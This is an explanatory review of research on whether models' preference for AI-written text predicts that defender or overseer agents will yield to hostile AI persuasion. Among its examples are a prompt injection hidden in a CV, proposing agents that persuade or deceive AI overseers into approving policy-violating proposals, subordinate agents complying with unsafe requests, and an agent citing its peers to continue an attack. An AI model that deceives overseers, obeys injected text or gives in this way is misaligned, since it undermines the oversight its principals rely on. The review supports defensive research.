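# Does AI-AI bias predict whether defender agents give in to adversarial AI persuasion?

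## AI-AI bias, defender agents and what prediction would mean

AI-AI bias is the tendency of a language model to choose options described by a language model more often than human judges do. Researchers reported it in experiments on low-stakes choices among consumer products, academic papers and films. Preferring one text to another is several steps removed from acting under pressure, but some readers have inferred from the bias that a hostile AI should find it easy to persuade an AI agent that guards a computer system. The word "predict" can also mean quite different things about how the preference and the action are related.

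### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, and writes whole answers by repeating this step. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, after which it will continue almost any text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is helpful. They then train it on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the resulting setup, in which the model plays the assistant and each message it receives carries a role that marks its source, such as the application's developer, the user or a software tool.

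Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It makes these behaviors more likely but doesn't guarantee them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models fall short of the written rules, including that no training process covers every situation and that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. A good record of refusing harmful requests from people in chat is therefore only partial evidence of how the same model will respond to a message from another machine.

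A model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as programs that search the web, run code or send email, and lets it work through a task over many steps. The people and organisations it works for are its principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal for the Claude models: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the users. Everything else in the conversation, including web pages and messages from other companies' agents, comes from non-principals.

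Prompt injection exploits this outside material by placing hostile instructions in anything an agent reads while doing its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Unlike database software, which can keep commands and data apart by design, a language model only predicts the next token in a text. David C therefore expects that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

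Developers instead try to teach models the missing boundary. Under OpenAI's rules, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI revised these rules in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change on this point. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an instruction inside an email or search result as information about that email or result.

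### Defenders that share a system with attackers

A defender agent is an AI agent that works for its human principals and whose jobs include refusing instructions from hostile parties. It might review code before release, approve requests for data, or watch over other agents. Such agents now share networks and documents with agents that others run, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) proposes a separate field of study for the threats that emerge or grow when AI agents interact. One such threat is adversarial persuasion, in which a hostile AI sends messages to change what another agent believes or does, against the wishes of that agent's principals. The hostile AI need not belong to an outside attacker. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts that during the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent cited its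 peers' actions as a reason to continue, though the agents involved may already have been misbehaving.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory version of the scenario. One agent submits a proposal and a second agent, the overseer, checks it against a written policy. Every proposal has grounds for rejection, such as a conflict with data-protection rules or a known type of code vulnerability. The proposing agent can send up to four messages. When the experimenters instructed it to persuade, the approval rate was 18 to 19 percentage points higher than in a baseline without that instruction, averaged over three kinds of review and many model pairings. When they instructed it to deceive, the rate was 31 to 36 points above the baseline. Some of the increase may come from persistence alone, because the baseline runs stopped at the overseer's first decision,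 while the persuading agents could continue after a refusal.

So AI agents can persuade AI overseers to change a no to a yes. This is a serious finding for anyone who plans to rely on such overseers, but it may have nothing to do with AI-AI bias. Every persuader in the experiment was an AI. Without a human persuader making the same case from the same position, we can't tell from the 18 points whether the overseers were more lenient toward an AI than they would have been toward a person.

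### The chain from preference to compliance

The blind experiments supply the starting point. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found, for instance, that models picked the product with a description by OpenAI's GPT-4 89% of the time, against 36% for people. To get from there to a defender agent that gives in, five further things have to hold:

1. The model also believes claims more readily when they come in AI-written text.
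2. It does more of what such text asks.
3. It still does so when it knows that the sender is an AI.
4. Safety training leaves the tendency in place.
5. The tendency survives explicit distrust, a condition in which the agent has a warning that the sender may be hostile or does not deserve trust.

If, for illustration, each of the five items on the list has an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

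A model that prefers AI-written text will not necessarily believe it more readily. When a model chooses between two descriptions of the same product, either answer is harmless and the model is prompted to recommend one. A code reviewer judges a claim that is true or false, can check it against a policy, and can reject every option. A model might well find an AI-written defence of faulty code better expressed than a human one and still be just as sure that the code is faulty.

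An agent's beliefs can also differ from what it says or does. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which examines how persuasion affects an agent's later work, warns that the stance an agent expresses need not reflect a change of belief, and finds that the effect on behaviour depends on the task and the measure used. An agent can comply without the credulity that the chain supposes. The model that approves the candidate with the doctored CV, for example, follows an instruction without coming to believe anything about the candidate. Refuting the chain would therefore not show that defender agents are safe, because they may give in for other reasons.

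At the later steps, safety training could reduce compliance with hostile requests from every sender without changing the preference for AI-written text. A model would then show a strong bias in a shopping test but refuse firmly in a security test. Explicit distrust of other agents may widen this gap, and developers already allow for it. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not follow instructions from agents that are not its principals, and that it can treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. Whether models act on such guidance when a capable adversary argues with them needs to be tested.

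### Style, label and role

An AI sender can differ from a human sender in its writing style, what information the receiving model has about it, and its role in the exchange. Readers can easily mistake an experiment that changes one of these for a test of another.

The style effect is the change in a model's response caused by how a text is written when its source is unstated. Laurito and colleagues measured only this effect, because they never told the models who wrote each text. A related effect, self-preference, is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. It would matter most if the attacker and defender ran on the same model.

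The label effect is the change caused by saying that the source is an AI or a human while the text stays the same. Among people, it often works in the opposite direction to the style effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites experiments in which readers rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy under a machine's byline, and others in which readers who did not know the source preferred AI-generated poems. A model could likewise favour AI prose until it is told the source. The label effect is hard to isolate, however. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an earlier test by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised the scores of blog posts and the name Gemini lowered them. Because models had written the posts and the names belonged to real products, style, quality and brand reputation could all have affected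 the scores.

The role effect is the change caused by the sender's position, such as user, supervisor, peer or outside document. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent asked another for something unsafe, sometimes as the superior and sometimes as the subordinate. Agents complied more often when they were the subordinate. Both parties were always AIs, so the difference can't be due to whether the sender was an AI or a human. Under Anthropic's rules, trust also depends on a party's role in the conversation, and explicitly not on what kind of entity it is.

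Label, role and style are hard to separate in practice. Humans usually reach a model as users, while other agents usually reach it as peers or through a tool, so an experiment that compares a human user with a peer agent changes both label and role. Style can also act as a cue to role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer where a text comes from by how it sounds, even when its assigned role contradicts this. A well-written message from a hostile AI might therefore succeed because it sounds like a trusted party, which is a different weakness from a bias towards AI writing and needs a different fix.

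### Three meanings of "predicts"

In its weakest sense, the claim that AI-AI bias predicts susceptibility to AI persuasion means only that models tend to prefer AI-written text and that agents sometimes yield to AI persuaders. Together, the experiments by Laurito and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues already support this. But knowing that both effects exist is little help in choosing a defender, because they might have unrelated causes and be strongest in different models.

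The bias would be useful to a security team if models that score higher on it also comply more with hostile AIs. A simple test with product descriptions could then replace an elaborate simulated attack. Psychologists and test designers call this predictive validity, the degree to which a score on one test forecasts behaviour in another setting. Establishing it requires running both tests on the same models, and on a good number of them. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) report this kind of evidence from a neighbouring area in *PowerBench*. They sent four types of request to 24 models and ranked the models by how often they refused each type. The rankings agreed well, with Spearman correlations between 0.61 and 0.88 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). But a bias score would have to forecast refusals from choices between harmless texts, not from other refusals, so there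 is no reason to expect agreement that close.

The strongest hypothesis is that one feature of a model causes both AI-AI bias and compliance with adversarial persuasion. Perhaps a model gives more weight to text it would have been likely to write itself, whether that text is an advertisement or an argument. Similar rankings of models on the two tests would not prove this, since older or weaker models might simply do badly on both. Different rankings would not refute it either, because safety training may have stopped the feature from causing compliance in some models but not others. To test for a common cause, researchers would need to alter it, for example by rewording the texts to look less like model output, and see whether bias and compliance fall together.

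### Compliance rates and a worked example

Two quantities keep these claims apart. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which an agent does what a hostile message asks. The AI-sender excess compares two such rates, with the message and the role held the same:

AI-sender excess = compliance rate for an AI sender − compliance rate for a human sender

The wording stays fixed, so the excess measures the effect of the label. If AI prose is more persuasive in itself, it raises both rates and the subtraction removes that effect, which a human attacker could also get by sending text from a chatbot. A score from blind choices reflects style, so it could predict the excess only if models that respond to AI style also tend to respond to the AI label.

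The excess can also be negative. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that would give somebody power or take it away. By contrast, *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that models leaked up to 23 percentage points more personal data when the recipient appeared to be an AI agent. Neither experiment used hostile persuasion, and the leakage study varied who would receive the data rather than who asked for it. Together, they still rule out the assumption that models are always more lenient with other AIs.

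Two hypothetical models, X and Y, each receive the same hostile messages, half under an AI's name and half under a person's.

| Model | Compliance, AI sender | Compliance, human sender | AI-sender excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Y | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

If a bias test predicted the excess perfectly, it would give Y the worse score. A buyer who treated the scores as a safety ranking would then install X, which would obey 300 out of 1,000 hostile messages from AIs, while Y would have obeyed 50.

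The buyer goes wrong because the bias test measures only the excess, while the rate that matters is the compliance rate for a human sender plus the excess. A model that complies with every request, for example, has an excess of zero. In experiments by Martorell and colleagues, average refusal of requests from ordinary human users ran from 1.3% in the most permissive model to 35.2% in the strictest. If hostile messages produce a similar spread, an excess of four points will seldom change how the models rank on overall compliance. Expressing the excess as a ratio makes the misreading worse, since Y complies five times as often with AIs as with people and X shows no difference.

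The excess does measure, more narrowly, how far results from human attackers carry over to AI attackers. If a team tested Y only with human attackers, it would record a failure rate of 1%, but the rate against AI attackers would be 5%. For X, the same tests would give the right figure, 30%.

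## Blind experiments in which models choose or judge texts

Any bias score that a security team could use would come from blind experiments, in which a model compares two texts without being told who wrote them. Unlike studies that name the author, correctly or falsely, these experiments measure only the effect of style.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected three kinds of human-written text: descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions. Each of the five models chose between the human versions and those written by itself and the other four.

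The researchers tried to keep the content of the two versions the same. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract, and a length instruction kept its abstract from running two or three times as long as the human one. The controls were looser for films, where the model received only a title and a year and wrote from memory, so its summary could mention different events from the human one.

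The choosing model then recommended one item of the pair. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers used the product prompt to tell the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one, even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". They gave the model each pair twice, once in each order, and excluded answers without a clear choice from their percentages.

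For comparison, 13 research assistants chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written each text. Six assistants judged each kind of item. The AI texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Unlike the models, they could say they had no preference.

| Item | Writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
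| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The last column shows AI-AI bias, which is very large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films. About a quarter of the 53-point gap for products comes from the human assistants, who chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, 14 points below an even split. The rest comes from the models, which chose them 89% of the time, 39 points above an even split.

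### What the human baseline can establish

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter in the journal that published the study, Yu (2025) pointed out that no text carried a label, so the models may have responded to surface regularities of style rather than to AI authorship itself. Human texts, especially those by amateurs, may also be less polished, in which case some of the preference would reflect real quality. Yu added that if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for such writing may reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

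Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since online sellers often hire professionals and academics take great care over their abstracts. They had recruited human judges because AI prose might communicate better, and they counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded the human judges' preference. They conceded more on authorship, accepting that the result could be a halo effect, in which the AI style of a description improves a model's opinion of the thing described. They still considered this a defect, because the style of a product description is poor evidence about the product.

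The weak point of the reply is that it treats the assistants' choices as the standard of correctness. Both texts in a product pair described the same product, so neither choice could be wrong. A gap between people and models shows that they respond differently to style, but not which of them is in error. In the earlier version, Laurito and colleagues allowed that models might be "superhuman" shoppers, but they thought it more likely that AI prose triggers a bias specific to models.

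The standard also depends on who the judges are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by people and by AI. When the AI worked from a prompt, without special training, the trained readers preferred the human passages by a factor of six to eight. The general readers judged the AI's writing better, and picked it in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. A language model that picked the AI passage 60% of the time would look heavily biased compared with the trained readers but normal compared with the general readers. People may also like a mixture of human and AI writing best. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for purely human and purely AI abstracts.

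Thirteen assistants are too few for a precise bias score, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this by calling for larger and more diverse groups. The product result would probably hold with different judges, because people would have to choose GPT-4's descriptions nearly nine times in ten to match the models' preference. The results for papers and films are less secure.

### A shared taste and the own-model premium

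The five-by-five design can also show whether models favour their own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the study's results from the counts in its public code repository. The counts cover 21,828 valid choices, and the recalculated percentages match all the published ones.

For each kind of item, the results form a grid with one row per writer and one column per chooser. Each cell holds y, the share of choices in which that chooser picked that writer's text over the human text. Żatuchin split each cell into parts:

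y = μ + a + b + γ + e

Here μ is the overall average, a is the appeal of the writer's text to every chooser, b is the chooser's leaning towards AI text by any writer, and e is the residual. The own-model premium, γ, applies only on the diagonal of the grid, where writer and chooser are the same model. Because every row and column has exactly one diagonal cell, the best estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others. For products this is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

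A difference that small could easily arise by chance, so Żatuchin ran a permutation test. If it makes no difference whether a model wrote the text it is judging, then pairing each writer with its own column is no more meaningful than pairing it with another model's column. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the five writers with the five choosers, and Żatuchin computed γ for all of them. The p-value is the fraction of pairings with a γ at least as high as that of the true pairing.

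Across all three kinds of item, the premium was +0.019, or 1.9 points, and 17 of the 120 pairings gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14). By dataset, it was +1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and +5.4 for films, none of them significant at the 0.05 level. The test would have detected a true pooled premium of five points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely in these data, but the test could have missed a premium of two or three points.

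A more conventional analysis, which treats each choice as independent evidence, would have found a highly significant premium (z = 3.9). Żatuchin rejects this analysis because the cells vary about four times as much as chance differences between individual choices can explain. The repository shows one source of the extra variation. When the researchers repeated a run of GPT-3.5 choosing between film summaries, it chose GPT-4's text 54% of the time, then 66%, then 70%, while its number of invalid answers rose.

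The models tended to prefer the same writers. All five choosers favored GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, picking them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 55% to 76% for GPT-3.5's. Even GPT-3.5 picked GPT-4's descriptions over human ones more often than it picked its own. If persuasion worked the same way, an attacker would gain little by using the same model as the defender and more by using whichever model writes most appealingly.

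Żatuchin discloses a business interest in whether AI systems have one taste or several. The author runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and the answer matters to its customers. The counts are public, so anyone can rerun the calculation. The finding covers only these five models, all from 2024 or earlier. Work by Wu and colleagues, which Żatuchin cites, offers indirect support for newer models. It found that 79% to 84% of the preferences inferred for web content were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude.

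### Position bias

Models often favour an option because of its place in the list. Laurito and colleagues give an example of how this can hide a preference. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the other 20% of cases picks the AI text nine times in ten. With both orders tested, the AI text wins half of the first group and 90% of the second:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

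The model prefers one author's texts 90% of the time when it chooses by content, but the experiment records a 58% preference. Testing both orders stops position from favouring either author, but choices based on position still pull the measured preference towards 50%.

In the actual data, position had a strong but uneven effect on choices. Żatuchin found position records for 27 runs, each consisting of one chooser's verdicts on one writer's texts. Choosers picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. Excluding items where the chooser picked a different text when the order was switched changed a run's result by 14.5 points on average and by 42 points at most.

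Ranking models by raw bias scores can partly rank them by position bias, the tendency to choose a text because of where it appears. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, well below its rate for other models' descriptions. But position decided its choice in 72% of the items with its own descriptions, compared with 26% of those with other models' descriptions. Among items where Llama chose the same text in both orders, its own descriptions won 83% of the time, slightly more often than other models' descriptions did.

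The switches also indicate that many of the preferences were weak. In the median run, swapping the order of the two texts reversed the choice for 40% of the items. A security rule that gave way so easily would be useless, but a shopper comparing two descriptions of the same product has no reason to stick with one.

### Choosing between CVs

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) applied a similar design to hiring, where the stakes are higher. They took 2,245 real CVs written before language models were widely used, removed the opening summary from each, and had models write a replacement from the rest of the CV. They then asked each model which of two summaries was stronger. The model saw only the summaries, in random order, and the AI version was kept to the typical length of a human one.

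Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the human ones. Xu and colleagues express this bias as the difference between the rates at which a model picks its own summary and the human one. Their figure of 82% for GPT-4o means that it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%, after statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. The controlled differences for the five larger models ranged from 67 to 82 points. Very small models showed much less bias, and one showed no preference for its own text.

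Controls for word count and tone may not capture what makes a summary good, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to judge pairs of summaries blind. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges thought the human-written ones were better. This is stronger evidence than a gap in average preferences because it compares the models' choices with human judgments of quality on the same pairs. However, each comparison had only three judges, who each judged 30 pairs.

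Despite the paper's title, its comparison with human text cannot separate self-preference from a general liking for AI prose, because the judging model always wrote the AI summary. The comparisons between models can separate the two, and their results look much like the shared taste in Żatuchin's analysis. GPT-4o and Llama both chose DeepSeek's summaries over their own, by 39 and 6.7 points, and DeepSeek also preferred its own to theirs. With statistical controls for quality, DeepSeek still modestly preferred its own text, by 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama. When human judgements of quality replaced those controls, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

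The researchers then simulated a shortlist. Each of five candidates had two entries, one with a human-written summary and one with an AI-written summary, and a model chose four of the ten entries for interviews. Averaged over the three models, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. A bias between equivalent texts can therefore affect who is selected when places are scarce.

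Instructions also reduced the bias. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary and to consider only its quality, Llama's bias fell from 79 to 30 points, GPT-4o's from 82 to 61, and DeepSeek's from 72 to 60. The instruction did not warn of any hostile party, so the result does not show how explicit distrust would affect the bias. But since one sentence in a prompt can cut the bias by more than half in one model and by a sixth in another, bias measured under one set of instructions is an unreliable basis for predicting how an agent will behave under another.

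### Judging answers that can be right or wrong

Developers often use models to judge other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that favoured its own answers would bias the results, and this concern prompted much of the research on self-preference. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on news summaries and found, as Xu and colleagues recount, that models better at recognising their own output also favoured it more. This suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as their own. However, later studies that Żatuchin reviews found no consistent ability across ten models to recognise their own text.

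Self-preference need not be an error, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To distinguish justified preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In mathematics comparisons where only one answer was right and the large Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

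When Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases were rare, so it was still a good judge on average. The models made this mistake less often when they could reason at length before the verdict.

Even this does not establish that the model favours itself. A judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by taking each case in which a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, replacing that answer with a similarly wrong or inferior one from another model, and asking for the verdict again. If the judge chooses the other model's bad answer just as often, its verdicts show no self-preference.

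In this test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers a 54% chance of winning on average, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 20-point difference can count as self-preference, and this was one of the larger cases. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control. On the news-summary datasets from the 2024 work, the bias reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 backing their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they backed other models' inferior ones. Reasoning before the verdict also looked less promising as a remedy, because with the control in place it helped some judges but made some Qwen models worse.

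Roytburg and colleagues found that some self-preference clearly remained in several larger models, especially on factual questions. Self-preference also varied in other recent experiments that Żatuchin summarises. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in models from four mid-tier families, though their test could have missed effects of up to 13 points.

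Roytburg and colleagues uncovered a failure that may matter more to a defender than the one they were looking for. A reviewing agent may approve a programming mistake in anyone's code if it would have made the same mistake itself. Attackers could exploit this weakness without any persuasion, and a reviewer running on a different model might catch the mistake, whether or not either agent favors AI text.

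### The familiarity account

One explanation of these results is that models favour text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and researchers summarise how well it predicted a whole text with a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, it is 20. Low perplexity means familiar text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) puts the account bluntly: models acting as judges in effect treat the likelihood of the words as the quality of the writing.

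The best direct evidence comes from Wataoka and colleagues, who found, according to Żatuchin's review, that judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, whoever had written it. Self-preference would then be a by-product of favoring familiar text, since a model's own output is usually familiar to it. Another experiment in the review suggests that style also contributes, because self-preference fell by a third to a half when researchers rewrote both answers in a common style.

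Familiarity could also explain a shared taste, since models learn from overlapping collections of text and may find one another's prose easy to predict. But a model should find its own output at least as predictable as anyone else's, so familiarity alone should produce an own-model premium. Żatuchin detected none, though a premium below about four points could exist. It is harder to explain why GPT-3.5 would pick GPT-4's descriptions more often than its own if it were choosing the more predictable text. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote better advertisements by standards that models share and the research assistants did not. Measuring each description's perplexity under each choosing model would help decide between these explanations.

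The strongest version of the prediction requires AI-AI bias and giving in to AI persuasion to have a common cause. If familiarity does influence models' choices, it could be that cause. But an attacker has to say something that conflicts with the defender's rules and knowledge, and fluent wording may not be enough to overcome that conflict.

A 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to measuring belief, and shows why style and content are hard to separate. As Żatuchin describes it, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. The same permutation test, applied to those results, gives an own-model premium of 14.8 points, the highest of all 24 possible pairings. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question restates what the model already believes, so when it later relies on that passage, it may be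 trusting its own style or agreeing with the content. The premium was also nearly as large for a model of the same family, which might share both its style and its beliefs.

If agreement is the cause, the result is mildly reassuring for security. A defender that favours claims matching its existing beliefs would tend to resist an attacker who contradicts them. It would be vulnerable when it and the attacker share a false belief. The type of question also matters. Another study in Żatuchin's review found that models favoured their own text when the prompt asked about style, but not when they had to answer factual questions from the passages.

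### From choosing an item to refusing a request

The shopping experiment did not offer refusal as an option, though it is a defender's most important one. If more than about half of a model's answers made no clear choice, Laurito and colleagues took this as a sign that the prompt needed changing. This is sensible in a study of preferences, but in a security test the answers they excluded would include the defender's successful refusals.

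The model also had no opponent. The writers of the product descriptions did not know its instructions, could not reply to an objection and did not want it to break a rule. A hostile agent looks for an argument that works, and a defender has a reason to resist it. These differences could make a defender more or less vulnerable than its shopping choices suggest.

A preference between equal options can also look more powerful than it is. Choosing the AI text 89% of the time amounts to odds of about 8 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that AI style also multiplied an agent's odds of approving a forbidden request by about 8.

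| Approval of a human-written request | Approval of the same request in AI style |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 1% | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

The style advantage is the same multiplier in every row. It decides the outcome for an agent that was undecided, but barely changes the absolute probability of giving in for one that was almost certain to refuse. A shopping test could at best supply the multiplier, and none of these blind experiments checked whether it carries over from products to forbidden requests. The shopping test and the main security tests also have few models in common.

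Some defenders do make the kind of choice these experiments studied. An agent may have to pick one of several software packages, suppliers or web sources that all look harmless. If an attacker had a model write the description of a malicious package, the agent might pick that package without being asked to break any rule. The results on products and CVs are a reasonable warning for that task.

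## Experiments that tell the model who wrote the text

An agent choosing a software package may not know who wrote the description, but agents that exchange messages often know they are reading another agent's text, because only agents use the channel or because the sender introduces itself. If models stop favouring AI text once they know its source, the blind results don't apply to these exchanges. Researchers measure this label effect by changing only the stated author.

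### Swapped labels on literary passages

*The human-authorship halo* used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each. The evaluators, 556 people and 13 models, saw Queneau's passage beside GPT-4's and chose the better example of the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote their own versions and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's.

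| Labels shown | People choosing the AI passage | 13 models choosing GPT-4's passage | 14 models choosing passages by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

The passages are the same in every row, so the last row measures the effect of the labels. People favoured passages with the human label, and the models did so about two and a half times as strongly. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did as a group.

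But the 34.3-point figure overstates the effect of a single label, because a swap changes both labels at once and so combines a penalty for the AI label with a bonus for the human one. An agent that reads one message from one sender sees only one label and has no other text to compare the message with.

The top row is also surprising, because without labels the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages less often than people did. AI-AI bias was about −6 points here, compared with +53 for GPT-4's product descriptions in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Queneau's writing is harder to beat than an online seller's, and a bias score for shopping evidently doesn't carry over even to another blind choice between texts.

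The original labels contrasted a famous author with a machine that had "generated" its text, so prestige might explain the result. The researchers repeated the test on models with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", then with the plainer "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Both times, the shift was about as large as with the original labels.

One of the styles was the lipogram, which has a rule anyone can check because the text must avoid a given letter, here "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Models chose it in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. An attacker could exploit a reviewer that relaxes a fixed rule because of who is named as the author. But some models may not have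 noticed the violation, since language models are known to be bad at counting letters, and GPT-4o Mini praised the passage for leaving out "e". The numbers are also small.

The models' explanations changed along with their choices. For a passage in Cockney dialect, models praised the translator's heavy phonetic spelling when the label was correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when the text was labelled as AI. Across 5,846 pairs of judgements in the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5%. In nearly all of those cases, the model reused at least one argument it had made for one text to support the other. Someone who audits a defender agent by reading its stated reasons could easily miss that a label had determined its choice.

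### Ratings of one text at a time

The penalty almost disappears in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same four then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. In some conditions the models were told that the author was "a person" or a language model, and in one they were told nothing about the author.

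Labelling a text as AI-written lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points in Mistral's model, 0.53 in DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 in xAI's Grok 2, compared with no label. OpenAI's o3-mini was the exception. It agreed slightly more when a text was labelled with either kind of author, by 0.60 points for an AI and 0.67 for a person, so it did not favour the AI label over the human one.

The rating scale explains part of the contrast with the literary experiment. The models usually agreed with unlabelled statements at 90% or more, which left little room for a human label to raise agreement. A firm opinion is also harder to change than a near-even choice between two passages. In addition, the models rated each statement alone, with no competing text under the opposite label.

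Although the penalty was small, the models did take sources into account. When the stated author was "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should hold the official Chinese view. Germani and Spitale suggest that models infer from the author's identity what the author ought to believe, and agree less with a text that doesn't fit. If agents do the same, an attacker's claimed identity would matter mainly because of how well it fits the request. For example, an agent might accept a request for the audit logs from a supposed auditor but refuse the same request from a supposed marketing assistant.

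Newer models also resisted labels when they judged logic. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments, some containing a fallacy, to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the labels gave different sources. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated the fallacious comments 3.35 when they were labelled human-written and 2.53 when they were labelled AI-written. The models' ratings showed no statistically significant difference between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons. In this experiment, labels thus swayed people more than models, the reverse of the literary result.

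*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), however, found that both people and models trusted the same information more when its label named a human author. It also found that the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing, were concentrated on the label.

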